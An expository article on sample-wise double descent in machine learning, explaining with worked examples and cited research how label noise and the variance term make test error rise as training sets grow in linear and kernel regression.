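# Why test error can rise as the training set grows: label noise, unexpressible targets and the variance term

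## What learning curves, bias and variance are

A learning curve shows how a model's error on new cases changes with the number of examples in its training set. The error usually falls as the training set grows. In some cases it falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called sample-wise double descent. A model trained on enough examples to reach the peak is worse than one trained on the smaller set at the dip before it.

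Researchers understand the effect best in linear regression and kernel regression, which are simple enough to have a formula for the expected error. In both, the error splits into bias and variance, and the rise in test error comes from the variance. Random errors in the training labels increase the variance, and so do parts of the true relationship that the model can't represent.

Learners that do not improve with more data have been documented since at least 1989, the date of the first published example known to Viering and Loog (2021). Yet in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, they report that in their experience most researchers expect more data to help, and they list papers that treat this as conventional wisdom.

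### Test error

A training set consists of n pairs, each with an input x (such as the size, age and location of a flat) and a label y (the price the flat sold for). The target f is the function that generates the labels before noise is added. Label noise is a random error ε, with mean zero and variance σ², added to each target value, so that y = f(x) + ε. A learning method takes the n pairs and returns a predictor. The test error is the mean squared difference between the predictor and the target on new inputs, averaged over training sets of size n.

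The averaging over training sets matters. Viering and Loog distinguish the curve one gets from a single training set at each size from the curve of the average over many. A single curve can go up at any point because the latest draw of examples was an unlucky one. A rise in the average has no such excuse, and it is the average that people mean by "the" learning curve. (In work on neural networks the same words often refer to a plot of error against training time. Viering and Loog keep the term "training curve" for that.)

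Test labels are noisy too, so scoring a predictor against them adds σ² to its error, however good the predictor is. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, subtracts this amount, and the definition above also omits it. Including it would raise the whole curve by σ² without changing its shape.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the target for one new input is 10. A model is trained separately on four training sets of the same size, and its predictions for that input are 6, 8, 10 and 12. The squared errors are 16, 4, 0 and 4, which average 6.

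The average prediction is 9, which misses the target by 1. The square of that miss is the bias, so the bias is 1. The single predictions lie at squared distances 9, 1, 1 and 9 from their own average, and the mean of these, 5, is the variance. Bias and variance add up to 6, the whole error. They always do: the error of a single prediction is its deviation from the average prediction plus the average prediction's own miss, and when one squares this sum and averages, the cross term vanishes because deviations from an average cancel. Averaging over new inputs as well gives

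test error = bias + variance.

Some statisticians use "bias" for the miss itself, before squaring. Here it always means the square.

Now suppose the training sets are larger and the four predictions are 4, 8, 12 and 16. Their average is 10, so the bias is zero, and the variance and test error are both 20. The model is now right on average but worse on nearly every individual training set, and a practitioner normally has only one. The numbers are invented, but when learning curves rise in linear and kernel regression, they rise in this way.

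### Linear regression, the minimum-norm solution and the ridge

A linear model with N inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Training looks for weights that minimise the squared differences between the model's outputs and the training labels. To fit the labels of all n training examples exactly, the weights must satisfy n equations in N unknowns. If there are fewer examples than weights, infinitely many settings of the weights do this, and the model is overparameterised. If there are more examples than weights and the labels are noisy, no setting does, and training returns the closest fit. The interpolation threshold is the point between these regimes where the model can only just fit every training label exactly. For linear regression, the threshold is at n = N, or α = 1, where α = n/N is the ratio of training examples to weights.

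Below the threshold, many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, so training needs a rule for choosing one. Take a model with two weights whose true values are (2, 1). A single noiseless example with input (3, 4) has the label 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. The true weights fit this example exactly, but so do (−2, 4) and (1.2, 1.6). The usual rule picks the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Here that is (1.2, 1.6), with a sum of 4, compared with 5 for the true weights and 20 for (−2, 4). No exact fit has a sum below 4. Geometrically, (1.2, 1.6) is the projection of the true weight vector onto the direction of the training input. The model learns the part of the true weight vector that lies along its training data and has zero weight in all perpendicular directions.

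When the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, the test error equals the squared distance between the learned and true weights, which here is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A different training input would give different learned weights. Averaged over all directions the input could take, the learned weights are half the true ones, (1, 0.5). This average gives a bias of 1.25, and the scatter of individual results around it adds a variance of 1.25. Variance can therefore arise without noisy labels, because the training inputs are chosen by chance. Label noise adds more variance, which can become very large near the threshold.

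In this setting, the bias never increases with n, as Nakkiran points out, because each new example can add a direction to those the data already span but can never remove one. If the test error rises, the variance must therefore have risen by more than the bias fell.

Ridge regression minimises the squared misfit plus λ times the sum of squared weights. The number λ, called the ridge, sets how much misfit is acceptable in exchange for small weights. In the example, the solution becomes (30, 40)/(25 + λ). A ridge of 25 halves the weights to (0.6, 0.8), and the model then predicts 5 for a training label of 10. As λ shrinks to zero, the weights return to (1.2, 1.6). Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) note in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that, in general, the minimum-norm solution is the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero, hence the name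 "ridgeless".

Training often produces the minimum-norm solution even when nobody has chosen it. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the misfit. For a linear model, each step is a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the span of those inputs. The only perfect fit in that span is the minimum-norm solution.

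### Kernels, modes and eigenvalues

Few real relationships are linear in the raw inputs, so kernel regression applies ridge regression to a list of features, which are functions of the input fixed before training. The list may be infinitely long, but nobody has to write it out, because the fitted function depends on the features only through the kernel K(x, x′). The kernel is the sum, over all features, of the feature's value at x times its value at x′. One can read K as a measure of how similar two inputs are.

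For a concrete kernel, let the input be an angle θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere on a circle, such as a wind direction at a place with no prevailing wind, and take

K(θ, θ′) = 1 + cos(θ − θ′) + 0.1 cos 2(θ − θ′).

The addition formula for cosines splits this into a sum of five products. Kernel regression with this K is therefore linear regression on five features: 1, cos θ, sin θ, √0.1 cos 2θ and √0.1 sin 2θ.

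Apart from their scale, these five functions are the kernel's modes, or eigenfunctions. Multiplying a mode by the kernel and averaging over the inputs rescales it without changing its shape, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For example, averaging K(θ, θ′) cos θ′ over all θ′ gives 0.5 cos θ, so cos θ is a mode with eigenvalue 0.5. The same calculation gives 1 for the constant, 0.5 for sin θ and 0.05 for each of the two double-angle modes. The eigenvalues 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05 form the kernel's spectrum. The spectrum depends on the inputs as well as on the formula for K, so if the angles clustered in the north, the modes would be different functions.

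The kernel learns modes with larger eigenvalues more readily. The double-angle features are small, so the model needs large weights to produce much of cos 2θ, and both the ridge and the minimum-norm rule favor small weights. A given amount of cos 2θ requires ten times as much squared weight as the same amount of cos θ. Trained on one example, the angle 0 with label 1, the ridgeless model learns the function (1 + cos θ + 0.1 cos 2θ)/2.1. Only a small part of this function is cos 2θ, even though cos 2θ alone would have fitted the example perfectly. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive the general rule that, without label noise, the error falls faster with n in modes with larger eigenvalues. They also find that the bias of kernel regression only decreases as n grows, as in the linear case.

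The function cos 3θ has eigenvalue zero under this kernel, so no setting of the five weights can produce it, however much data the model gets. If the target contains a cos 3θ term, that term is an unexpressible component.

Linear regression is a kernel method. Canatar and colleagues observe that when its inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, each input coordinate is a mode and all the eigenvalues are equal. The widely used Gaussian kernel, by contrast, has infinitely many modes, so n is always smaller than the number of modes, and the kernel can fit any finite set of labels at distinct inputs. Peaks are still possible because modes with equal eigenvalues can form groups, and each group behaves much like a separate linear regression.

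### Three axes for double descent

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) plotted test error against the number of parameters in the model, the length of training, and the number of training examples. In some of their neural networks, they found a peak along each of these axes. The three patterns are called model-wise, epoch-wise (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and sample-wise double descent, respectively. Most readers who know the term probably met it in its model-wise form, which is also how the recent review *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* introduces it.

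In linear regression, adding parameters at fixed n lowers α through the threshold at 1, while adding examples to a fixed model raises α through the same threshold. But adding parameters may also let the model express more of the target, and Hastie and colleagues show that bias can fall for that reason alone. Adding examples doesn't change what the model can express.

The axes also differ in practice. *Information FOMO*, an article on removing misleading data from training sets, argues that one can try several model sizes or stopping times and avoid the bad ones, whereas the amount of data is nearly always fixed and often too small for such trials. From here on, the horizontal axis is the number of training examples unless stated otherwise.

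### The peak before it had a name

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to 1989, when Vallet, Cailton and Refregier trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and obtained learning curves with a double descent. Their companion paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (1989), related the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues of the training inputs' covariance matrix. The pseudo-inverse is the matrix operation that yields the minimum-norm solution. Statistical physicists, whose methods suit systems with very many parts, took up the problem and let n and N go to infinity together with α fixed. In 1990 Opper and three co-authors proved, for particular settings, that the error of the pseudo-inverse solution drops as soon as α moves away from 1.

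In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, Krogh and Hertz analysed a single linear unit that learns to imitate a "teacher" unit of the same kind. Without noise, the test error as a share of its starting value is 1 − α below the threshold α = 1 and zero above it, so N examples are enough to recover the teacher exactly. When noise disturbs the weights during training, which is different from label noise, the extra error grows like 1/(√α − 1) as α falls towards 1. In *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (1992), they studied errors in the training examples and found that these errors make the test error start to rise after a finite training time. A weight decay (in effect, a ridge) equal to the noise variance suppressed the rise.

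Pattern recognition researchers called the effect peaking and found it in the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant, a classifier equivalent to minimum-norm regression. The abstract of *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features* describes how the error falls to a minimum, rises to a maximum where the sample size equals the dimension of the data, and falls again. Raudys and Duin worked out an approximate theory for finite samples in 1998. According to Viering and Loog's summary, one of the three terms in their error formula grows with n, because the classifier divides by estimated eigenvalues and a slight error in estimating a small one has a large effect. Skurichina and Duin showed in the same year that adding purely random features can improve the classifier at n = N, because this moves α away from 1. In Duin's experiments the linear support vector machine, which fits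 its data by a different criterion, showed no peak, so the choice of fitting method evidently matters. *On the Peaking Phenomenon of the Lasso* (2009) cites the peak as already documented for every method that uses the pseudo-inverse of the sample covariance matrix.

The name "double descent" came from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They wanted to know why neural networks that fit their training data perfectly can still predict well, and they studied how test error changes with model size. One of their experiments used random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly drawn frequencies that serve as fixed features for a linear regression. As the number of features grows, the method approaches kernel regression with the Gaussian kernel. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the test error peaked at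 10,000 features, then dropped below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues treated the pattern as one that earlier work had overlooked. Loog and colleagues objected in a letter to the journal, and they were right about priority. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* also credits the physicists with the first observation, and the later work with recognising what it meant for modern machine learning.

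The 1989 peaks were in learning curves, so they were first seen as the number of training examples varied. Training set size then got less attention for a while, until Nakkiran's 2019 note brought attention back to it with a very simple example. In a linear regression with 1,000 weights and a little label noise, test error rises as the training set approaches 1,000 examples.

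## How label noise produces a peak in linear regression

The simplest model with a sample-wise peak is linear regression on d independent Gaussian inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Nakkiran's 2019 note analyzes this model. The true weights form a vector β of norm 1, and each label is the dot product of the input and β, plus noise of variance σ². Training is ridgeless, and α is n/d.

The test error is the average squared distance between the learned weights and β, so a model trained on no data, whose weights are all zero, has an error of 1. Any model with an error above 1 is worse than always predicting zero.

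### The signal part and the noise part

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, and ε the vector of label errors. The labels are then Xβ + ε. Training multiplies them by the pseudo-inverse X⁺, and since this is a linear operation, the result splits in two:

learned weights = X⁺Xβ + X⁺ε.

The first term is the signal part, the weights training would return if every label were correct, which equals the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs. The second term is the noise part, the weights training would return if the labels consisted only of the errors.

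Below the threshold, the training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Projecting a vector onto this subspace keeps, on average, a fraction α = n/d of its squared length. Any component of the projection perpendicular to β is equally likely to point in either direction, so the average projection points along β and has length α. The average learned weights are therefore αβ. They differ from the true weights by (1 − α)β, so the bias is (1 − α)².

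The scatter of the projections around this average is their mean squared length minus the squared length of their mean, or α − α² = α(1 − α). In the earlier example, the true weights were (2, 1) and α was 1/2, so multiplying both formulas by the weights' squared length, 5, gives 1.25 for each, as before.

The label errors have mean zero and don't depend on the inputs. The noise part therefore adds nothing to the bias, and its average squared length simply joins the variance. For large d this length is σ²α/(1 − α), for reasons that take up the next two subsections. Altogether, for α below 1:

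bias = (1 − α)²

variance = α(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α)

test error = (1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α)

Above the threshold the training inputs span the whole space, and the projection of β is β itself. The bias and the first variance term vanish, and only noise remains:

test error = σ²/(α − 1).

Hastie and colleagues get the same totals but divide them differently between bias and variance. They hold the training inputs fixed and let only the label errors vary, so their bias is the whole of 1 − α and their variance is the noise term alone.

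### Why fitting the noise takes large weights

The problem appears even in a model with two weights. Let the true weights be (2, 1), and let the first training input be (1, 0) with the label 2.1, where the correct value is 2. The minimum-norm solution is (2.1, 0), and its squared distance from the true weights is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. A second example has input (1, 0.1) and label 2.0, where the correct value is 2.1. Only the weights (2.1, −1) fit both labels, and their squared distance from the true weights is 4.01, about four times as large as with one example.

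It did so because the two inputs are nearly the same. They differ by 0.1 in the second coordinate and their noisy labels differ by −0.1, so the second weight has to be −1. If the second input had been (0, 1), the same label error of −0.1 would have led to the weights (2.1, 0.9) and an error of only 0.02.

The singular values of X measure this kind of redundancy for any number of examples. Below the threshold, the smallest singular value is the length of the shortest combination of training inputs whose squared coefficients add up to 1. If it is tiny, some of the inputs almost cancel each other out, but the same combination of their label errors still has variance σ². To reproduce an error of size σ from a vector of length s, the model needs weights of size σ/s. For a given X, the average squared length of the noise part is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over all singular values s.

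When n is far below d, random inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, so no singular value of the data matrix is small. Nakkiran adds that examples and input coordinates are interchangeable in a Gaussian matrix, so the matrix is well conditioned when n is far below d for the same reason as when n is far above d.

Close to the threshold, one good example can sharply reduce the smallest singular value. In a thought experiment from the note, d − 1 training inputs are perfectly perpendicular, and each has the typical length √d. (The note gives the length as d, apparently by mistake, but the conclusion is the same.) All singular values then equal √d, or about 32 when d = 1,000. Now add one random Gaussian input. Its squared length is about 1,000, and almost all of it lies in directions that the old inputs already cover, with only about 1 unit in the remaining direction. Subtracting the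 covered part leaves a vector of length about 1. Rescaling the coefficients of this combination so that their squares sum to 1 shortens the vector to about 0.7, so the smallest singular value falls from 32 to about 0.7 or less.

Real training inputs are worse because they were not perpendicular to begin with. The smallest singular value of a large Gaussian matrix is about the difference between the square roots of its two dimensions (Rudelson and Vershynin, *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, 2010). For d = 1,000, this gives 9.3 at n = 500, 1.6 at n = 900 and 0.16 at n = 990. For a square matrix the estimate gives zero, but the true order of magnitude is 1/√d, here about 0.03 (*The least singular value of a random square matrix is O(n^{-1/2})*, 2008). With σ = 0.1, the direction with the smallest singular value then contributes an error of roughly 0.01/0.001 = 10, ten times the error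 of a model with no data.

Past the threshold, the smallest singular value rises again, reaching about 13 at n = 2,000. The extra examples provide repeated measurements of every direction, so the errors in their labels begin to average out.

This fall and recovery isn't limited to Gaussian data. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, uses a general matrix theorem to show that adding a column to a matrix can never raise its smallest singular value while there are fewer columns than rows, and can never lower it afterwards. McKelvey applies the theorem to added parameters, but transposing the matrix extends it to added training examples.

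However, the theorem allows the smallest singular value to stay constant, so the peak is not inevitable. McKelvey calls a design with equal singular values "variance optimal". If an experimenter could choose d perpendicular training inputs of length √d, the sum of 1/s² after n of them would be only n/d. The test error would then be (1 − α) + σ²α, which falls steadily up to n = d for any σ below 1. The harm comes from random inputs that overlap, not from having as many examples as weights.

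### Adding one example at a time

We can calculate exactly how the noise part grows by adding one example to n existing ones. Let T(n) be the sum of 1/s² after n examples. The noise part then has an average squared length of σ²T(n).

The new input has one component in the span of the old inputs and another, of length h, perpendicular to that span. The component in the span is a linear combination of the old inputs with coefficients c₁, …, cₙ. To fit the new label and keep the old fits intact, the weights can move only along the perpendicular component. The distance they must move is the gap between the new label and the model's current prediction, divided by h.

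Noise enters this gap twice. The new label has its own error, with variance σ². The current prediction is also off, because the model has fitted the old label errors, and this adds σ²(c₁² + … + cₙ²). The movement is at right angles to everything the model has learned so far, so its squared length simply adds to the total:

T(n+1) = T(n) + (1 + c₁² + … + cₙ²)/h².

Nakkiran derives this equation by matrix algebra, then replaces the random quantities with their averages. A Gaussian input has one unit of squared length per dimension on average, and d − n dimensions are still unconstrained, so h² averages d − n. The sum of squared coefficients averages T(n). Each new example therefore adds about (1 + T)/(d − n).

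The growth feeds on itself. The more noise the model has already fitted, the further its next prediction is off, and the less room remains in which to correct it. For large d one can treat α as continuous, with each example raising it by 1/d. The step then becomes the differential equation

dT/dα = (1 + T)/(1 − α), with T = 0 at α = 0,

and its solution is T = α/(1 − α).

The only approximate step is using the average of h² where the calculation needs the average of 1/h², which for Gaussian inputs is 1/(d − n − 2). With this value in place of 1/(d − n), the recursion gives the exact average, T = n/(d − n − 1). *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves the same formula in a different way, along with its counterpart above the threshold, d/(n − d − 1). The paper's test error is higher by σ² because it includes the noise on the test labels. At n = d −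 1, d and d + 1 the average is infinite, because so few dimensions are free by then that h comes close to zero too often for 1/h² to have a finite average.

### A regression with 1,000 weights

Nakkiran's example has d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1. The variance of the label noise is then 0.01, one per cent of the variance of the target. The large-d formulas give these values:

| Training examples | Bias | Variance from the choice of inputs | Variance from label noise | Test error |
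|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 980 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 990 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A model trained on 980 examples has no lower test error than one trained on 500, and a model trained on 990 does no better than one trained on none. The error doesn't return to its earlier minimum of 0.19 until about n = 1,053, so someone with 900 examples would have to add about 150 more to get back to the error they started with.

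Below the threshold, each added example lowers the signal error, 1 − α, by 0.001. It also raises the error from label noise, by about 0.00004 at n = 500, 0.001 at n = 900 and 0.1 at n = 990. Test error stops falling and starts rising at n = 900 because the two changes are equal there.

For a general noise level, the same balance requires σ²/(1 − α)² = 1, so the minimum is at α = 1 − σ, where the error is 2σ − σ². Noisier labels move the minimum to a smaller training set and make the dip shallower. With σ = 0.5, the minimum is at n = 500 with an error of 0.75, and the error rises from there to the threshold, over half the range. Hastie and colleagues state the result in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ², where r is the length of the true weight vector. The minimum is then at α = 1 − σ/r.

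When σ exceeds 1, the minimum would lie at a negative α, so the error rises from the first example all the way to the threshold. It drops below 1 again only when α exceeds 1 + σ². With σ = 2 and 1,000 weights, least squares needs more than 5,000 examples to beat a model that always predicts zero.

The norm of the learned weights confirms that noise causes the peak. Below the threshold, the squared norm is α + σ²α/(1 − α), according to a formula by Hastie and colleagues. In the example, it is 0.99 at n = 900, close to the true value of 1, and 1.98 at n = 990, where half of it comes from fitted noise. The squared norm diverges at α = 1, as does the test error.

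### How well the formulas describe real training sets

Nakkiran simulated this regression with 50 trials and plotted their mean at each training set size. The simulated curve falls, rises to a peak at n = 1,000 and falls again, closely matching the formulas. Canatar and colleagues found the same agreement at several noise levels, with 800 inputs and 15 trials.

Close to the peak, the agreement can't be exact. At n = 990, the finite-size formula of Belkin and colleagues gives 1.11 instead of 1.00. At n = 1,000, the true average is infinite, but the mean of 50 trials is always finite, so the height of a simulated peak depends on the particular trials.

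The peak is partly due to rare training sets that produce very large errors, which can make the average error infinite. In *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, Zhu and Lu (2026) study how the error varies with the random draw of training inputs. For fixed n and d, they find that the probability of an error above some large value x falls roughly as x to the power −(|d − n| + 1)/2. At n = d this is 1/√x, so making x a hundred times larger makes the probability only ten times smaller. A single singular value close to zero is enough to produce such an error. Adding a ridge penalty makes these errors rarer, but choosing a different exact fit does not help. Zhu and Lu show that every linear model that fits all its training labels must also fit their noise within the span of the training inputs.

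The rise also occurs in typical training sets, not only in rare ones. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, point out that limits for infinite d cannot alone show that more data hurts at a given finite size. They calculated how far the error of individual training sets scatters around its limit, and drew 95 per cent bands for a regression with 100 weights and between 1 and 200 examples. For some pairs of sizes below n = 100, the bands don't overlap, and the larger training set has the higher error for nearly every draw of the inputs.

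Hastie and colleagues prove that the formulas also hold for non-Gaussian inputs, as long as the inputs are independent and their distribution has mean 0, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four. The error above the threshold is σ²/(α − 1) even for correlated inputs, but correlations change the curve below the threshold because the minimum-norm rule then favours some directions over others.

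### The same regression without noise

With σ = 0, the test error is 1 − α, which falls linearly from 1 and reaches 0 at n = d, as Krogh and Hertz found for their noiseless linear unit. The variance is still not monotonic. It equals α(1 − α), which rises to 1/4 at α = 1/2 and then falls back to zero. Canatar and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the variance peaks there and stays finite.

The variance is small at first because every model has learned almost nothing and predicts values near zero. It is small again near the threshold, where every model has learned almost all of β. In between, the variance is larger because each model has learned a different part of β. While the variance rises, the bias falls faster, so their sum never increases. A rising variance is therefore not enough to make the test error rise.

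Without label noise, the training inputs at n = d are just as badly conditioned, with the same tiny smallest singular value. This causes no error in exact arithmetic, because the label of an almost redundant input is consistent with the others. The labels give d correct equations for d unknown weights, and β is the only solution.

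## The variance term in kernel regression

In the linear regression above, every direction was equally easy to learn, so the ratio α and the noise level determined the whole learning curve. A kernel's modes usually have unequal eigenvalues, so at a given n the model has learned some modes almost completely and others hardly at all. Canatar and colleagues found a formula for the test error that applies to kernels in general. It depends on n, the ridge λ, the noise variance σ², the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients in the kernel's modes.

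### The formula

Write the target as a sum of modes, each scaled to have mean square 1. Let aᵢ be the coefficient of mode i and ηᵢ its eigenvalue. Then aᵢ² is the target's power in that mode, and the powers add up to the mean square of the target. (An unexpressible component would add a further term.)

The first step is to find the effective regularisation κ, which solves

κ = λ + Σ κηᵢ/(κ + nηᵢ).

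The sum runs over all modes. Because κ stands on both sides, one usually has to solve the equation numerically. With no data, κ is the ridge plus the sum of all eigenvalues, which for the circle kernel with the spectrum 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and no ridge makes 2.1. It then falls as n grows. To see why, divide the equation by κ:

1 = λ/κ + Σ ηᵢ/(κ + nηᵢ).

A larger n makes the right-hand side smaller, and only a smaller κ can bring it back to 1.

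Next comes the fraction of each mode that the model has learned:

Lᵢ = nηᵢ/(nηᵢ + κ).

The model's predictions, averaged over many training sets of size n, have the coefficient Lᵢaᵢ on mode i. A mode is half learned if its eigenvalue is κ/n, 91 per cent learned if its eigenvalue is ten times that, and 9 per cent learned if it is a tenth of that.

The last ingredient is γ, the sum of the squared fractions divided by n:

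γ = (L₁² + L₂² + …)/n.

It lies between 0 and 1. The error then splits as follows:

bias = Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² aᵢ²

variance = γ/(1 − γ) × (bias + σ²)

The bias is a weighted sum of the target's power in each mode, with weights near one for modes the model has yet to learn and near zero for modes it has learned. Adding the bias and variance gives a test error of (bias + γσ²)/(1 − γ).

### How errors spread between modes

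The variance contains the bias, which may seem odd, but a simpler problem with the same test error helps to explain why. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, describe this problem for linear regression in any number of dimensions, including infinitely many. Suppose someone measures each coefficient aᵢ directly, once, with a random error of variance (E + σ²)/n, where E is the test error of the original regression, and then multiplies the measurement by Lᵢ.

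The multiplication loses a fraction 1 − Lᵢ of the coefficient, and the squares of these losses add up to the bias. The measurement errors contribute Lᵢ²(E + σ²)/n per mode. Summed over all modes, this gives

variance = γ(E + σ²).

Since E is itself bias plus variance, the variance appears on both sides. Solving for it gives the factor γ/(1 − γ).

The test error appears in its own formula because the modes interfere. Over all angles, cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated, but at a handful of training angles they usually are correlated, so an error in one coefficient causes errors in others. A disturbance of size bias + σ² creates a variance γ times as large, which acts as a further disturbance and adds γ² times the original amount, and so on. The total variance is therefore bias + σ² multiplied by γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.5 and 99 for γ = 0.99. Noise built up in much the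 same way in the linear regression, where each new example added to errors the model had already fitted.

Kernel regression fits all the modes jointly, so only the part of the target that the model still gets wrong adds to the noise in the "measurement" of a mode. Cheng and Montanari reject the explanation that this measurement is an average, over the training set, of each label times the mode's value at that input. They do so partly because it gives the wrong noise level, since such averages scatter in proportion to the whole target.

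### Why only the variance can rise

As n grows and κ falls, every Lᵢ increases. Each term (1 − Lᵢ)²aᵢ² therefore shrinks or stays at zero, so the bias cannot rise.

The variance is the product of two factors. The first, bias + σ², falls with n but never below σ². The second, γ/(1 − γ), starts at zero and can become very large if γ comes close to 1. When the labels carry noise, the variance is therefore at least σ²γ/(1 − γ). Without noise, the bias may shrink fast enough to cancel the growth of the second factor, as it does in linear regression.

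This conclusion depends on the definition of bias. Cheng and Montanari split the error as Hastie and colleagues do, holding the training inputs fixed. Their bias is the bias above divided by 1 − γ, and their variance is σ²γ/(1 − γ). The total is the same, but their bias includes the factor 1/(1 − γ), which can grow, so their bias may rise too.

Equal eigenvalues should give back the results for linear regression. Take N modes with eigenvalue 1/N each, no ridge, and a target with total power 1. For α = n/N below 1, the equation for κ reduces to 1 = 1/(κ + α), so κ = 1 − α. Every mode is then learned to the fraction α, and γ = Nα²/n = α. The bias is (1 − α)², and the variance is

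α/(1 − α) × ((1 − α)² + σ²) = α(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α),

exactly as before. Above the threshold κ is zero, every Lᵢ is 1 and γ is N/n = 1/α. The bias vanishes and the variance is σ²/(α − 1), again the earlier result.

In the earlier regression with 1,000 weights, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 at n = 900 and 100 at n = 990. A noise variance of only 0.01 therefore leads to an error of about 1 at n = 990.

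### A fixed supply of learnability

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive the same formula in a way that makes γ easier to interpret. They take a single function of mean square 1 as the target, train the model on it, and average the product of target and prediction over all inputs. They call the result the function's learnability. It is 0 if the model has learned nothing of the function and 1 if it has learned it perfectly. For a mode, the formula's value for the learnability is Lᵢ. (Their κ equals κ/n in the notation used here.)

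Learnability follows a conservation law. If we use each function in any complete set of uncorrelated functions with mean square 1 as the target in turn, with the same n training inputs, their learnabilities add up to exactly n without a ridge and to less than n with one. The law holds for every training set on which the kernel can fit arbitrary labels.

The proof uses the fact that, as in the linear case, ridgeless training projects the target onto the n-dimensional space spanned by the features of the training inputs. The learnabilities sum to the trace of this projection, which is n because the trace of a projection equals the dimension of the space it projects onto.

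For the circle kernel, the theory gives the exact sum of the learnabilities but only approximates the individual values. After one training example, the true average learnabilities of the five modes are their eigenvalues divided by 2.1, or 0.48, 0.24, 0.24, 0.02 and 0.02, which add up to 1, as the law requires. The formula for Lᵢ was derived for large n, but its values are only slightly off even though n is only 1 here. It gives 0.41, 0.26, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.03, which also add up to 1 apart from rounding.

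Without a ridge, each additional training example raises the modes' total learnability by one. Simon and colleagues show that a mode with learnability Lᵢ gets a share of that increase proportional to Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), so half-learned modes gain the most, and modes that are fully learned or hardly learned gain little.

The same products determine the overfitting coefficient, 1/(1 − γ). Substituting the equation for κ into the definition of γ gives

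1/(1 − γ) = n / (Σ Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ) + nλ/κ).

The coefficient is the test error of a model trained on pure noise of variance 1, measured against equally noisy labels. It is large when the denominator is small, which happens if there is no ridge and hardly any mode is partly learned. The first n modes then account for all n units, leaving none for the others. This occurs when the eigenvalues drop sharply after mode n, and Simon and colleagues identify it as the cause of double-descent peaks.

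How sharp does the drop have to be? Suppose a kernel has 100 modes with eigenvalue 1 and another 100 with a smaller eigenvalue, and there is no ridge. The formula gives these overfitting coefficients:

| Eigenvalue of the second 100 modes | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 51 | 6.0 |

If the second eigenvalue is a quarter of the first, the coefficient has no peak at n = 100 and keeps growing towards n = 200, where the number of examples equals the kernel's total number of modes. If the second eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller than the first, there is a slight local peak around n = 100, and if it is ten thousand times smaller, the peak is very high. In this last case, the first group has a learnability of 0.99 at n = 100 and the second group 0.01. By n = 150, the second group has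 a learnability of about 0.5 and the coefficient is back down to 6.

The kernel has 200 modes, so it can fit every label exactly at all three sizes, including at the n = 100 peak. The peak occurs where the model has used up the modes it learns readily. It then has to fit the remaining discrepancies, including noise, by putting very large weights on the other modes or by distorting the readily learned ones.

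### Why a smooth spectrum has no sharp peak

Many kernels have eigenvalues that decay gradually, without a gap. A simple case is a power law in which the i-th eigenvalue is i⁻ᵖ, with p above 1 so that their sum is finite. The learned fraction is then 1/(1 + (κ/n)iᵖ). As n grows, κ/n falls, and the boundary between learned and unlearned modes moves to higher i. The transition keeps its shape on a logarithmic scale for i, however, and only its position shifts. At every n, some modes are half learned, and their number grows in proportion to n.

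For large n, integrals approximate the sums over modes. Without a ridge, γ is then the integral of 1/(1 + xᵖ)² divided by the integral of 1/(1 + xᵖ), both from zero to infinity. This ratio equals 1 − 1/p, so the overfitting coefficient is p and does not depend on n. The test error is p × bias + (p − 1)σ², which falls towards (p − 1)σ² as the bias vanishes. With p = 2, fitting the label noise adds σ² to the test error, however many examples there are. A ridgeless model with this spectrum never averages out the noise, but its error also has no peak at large n.

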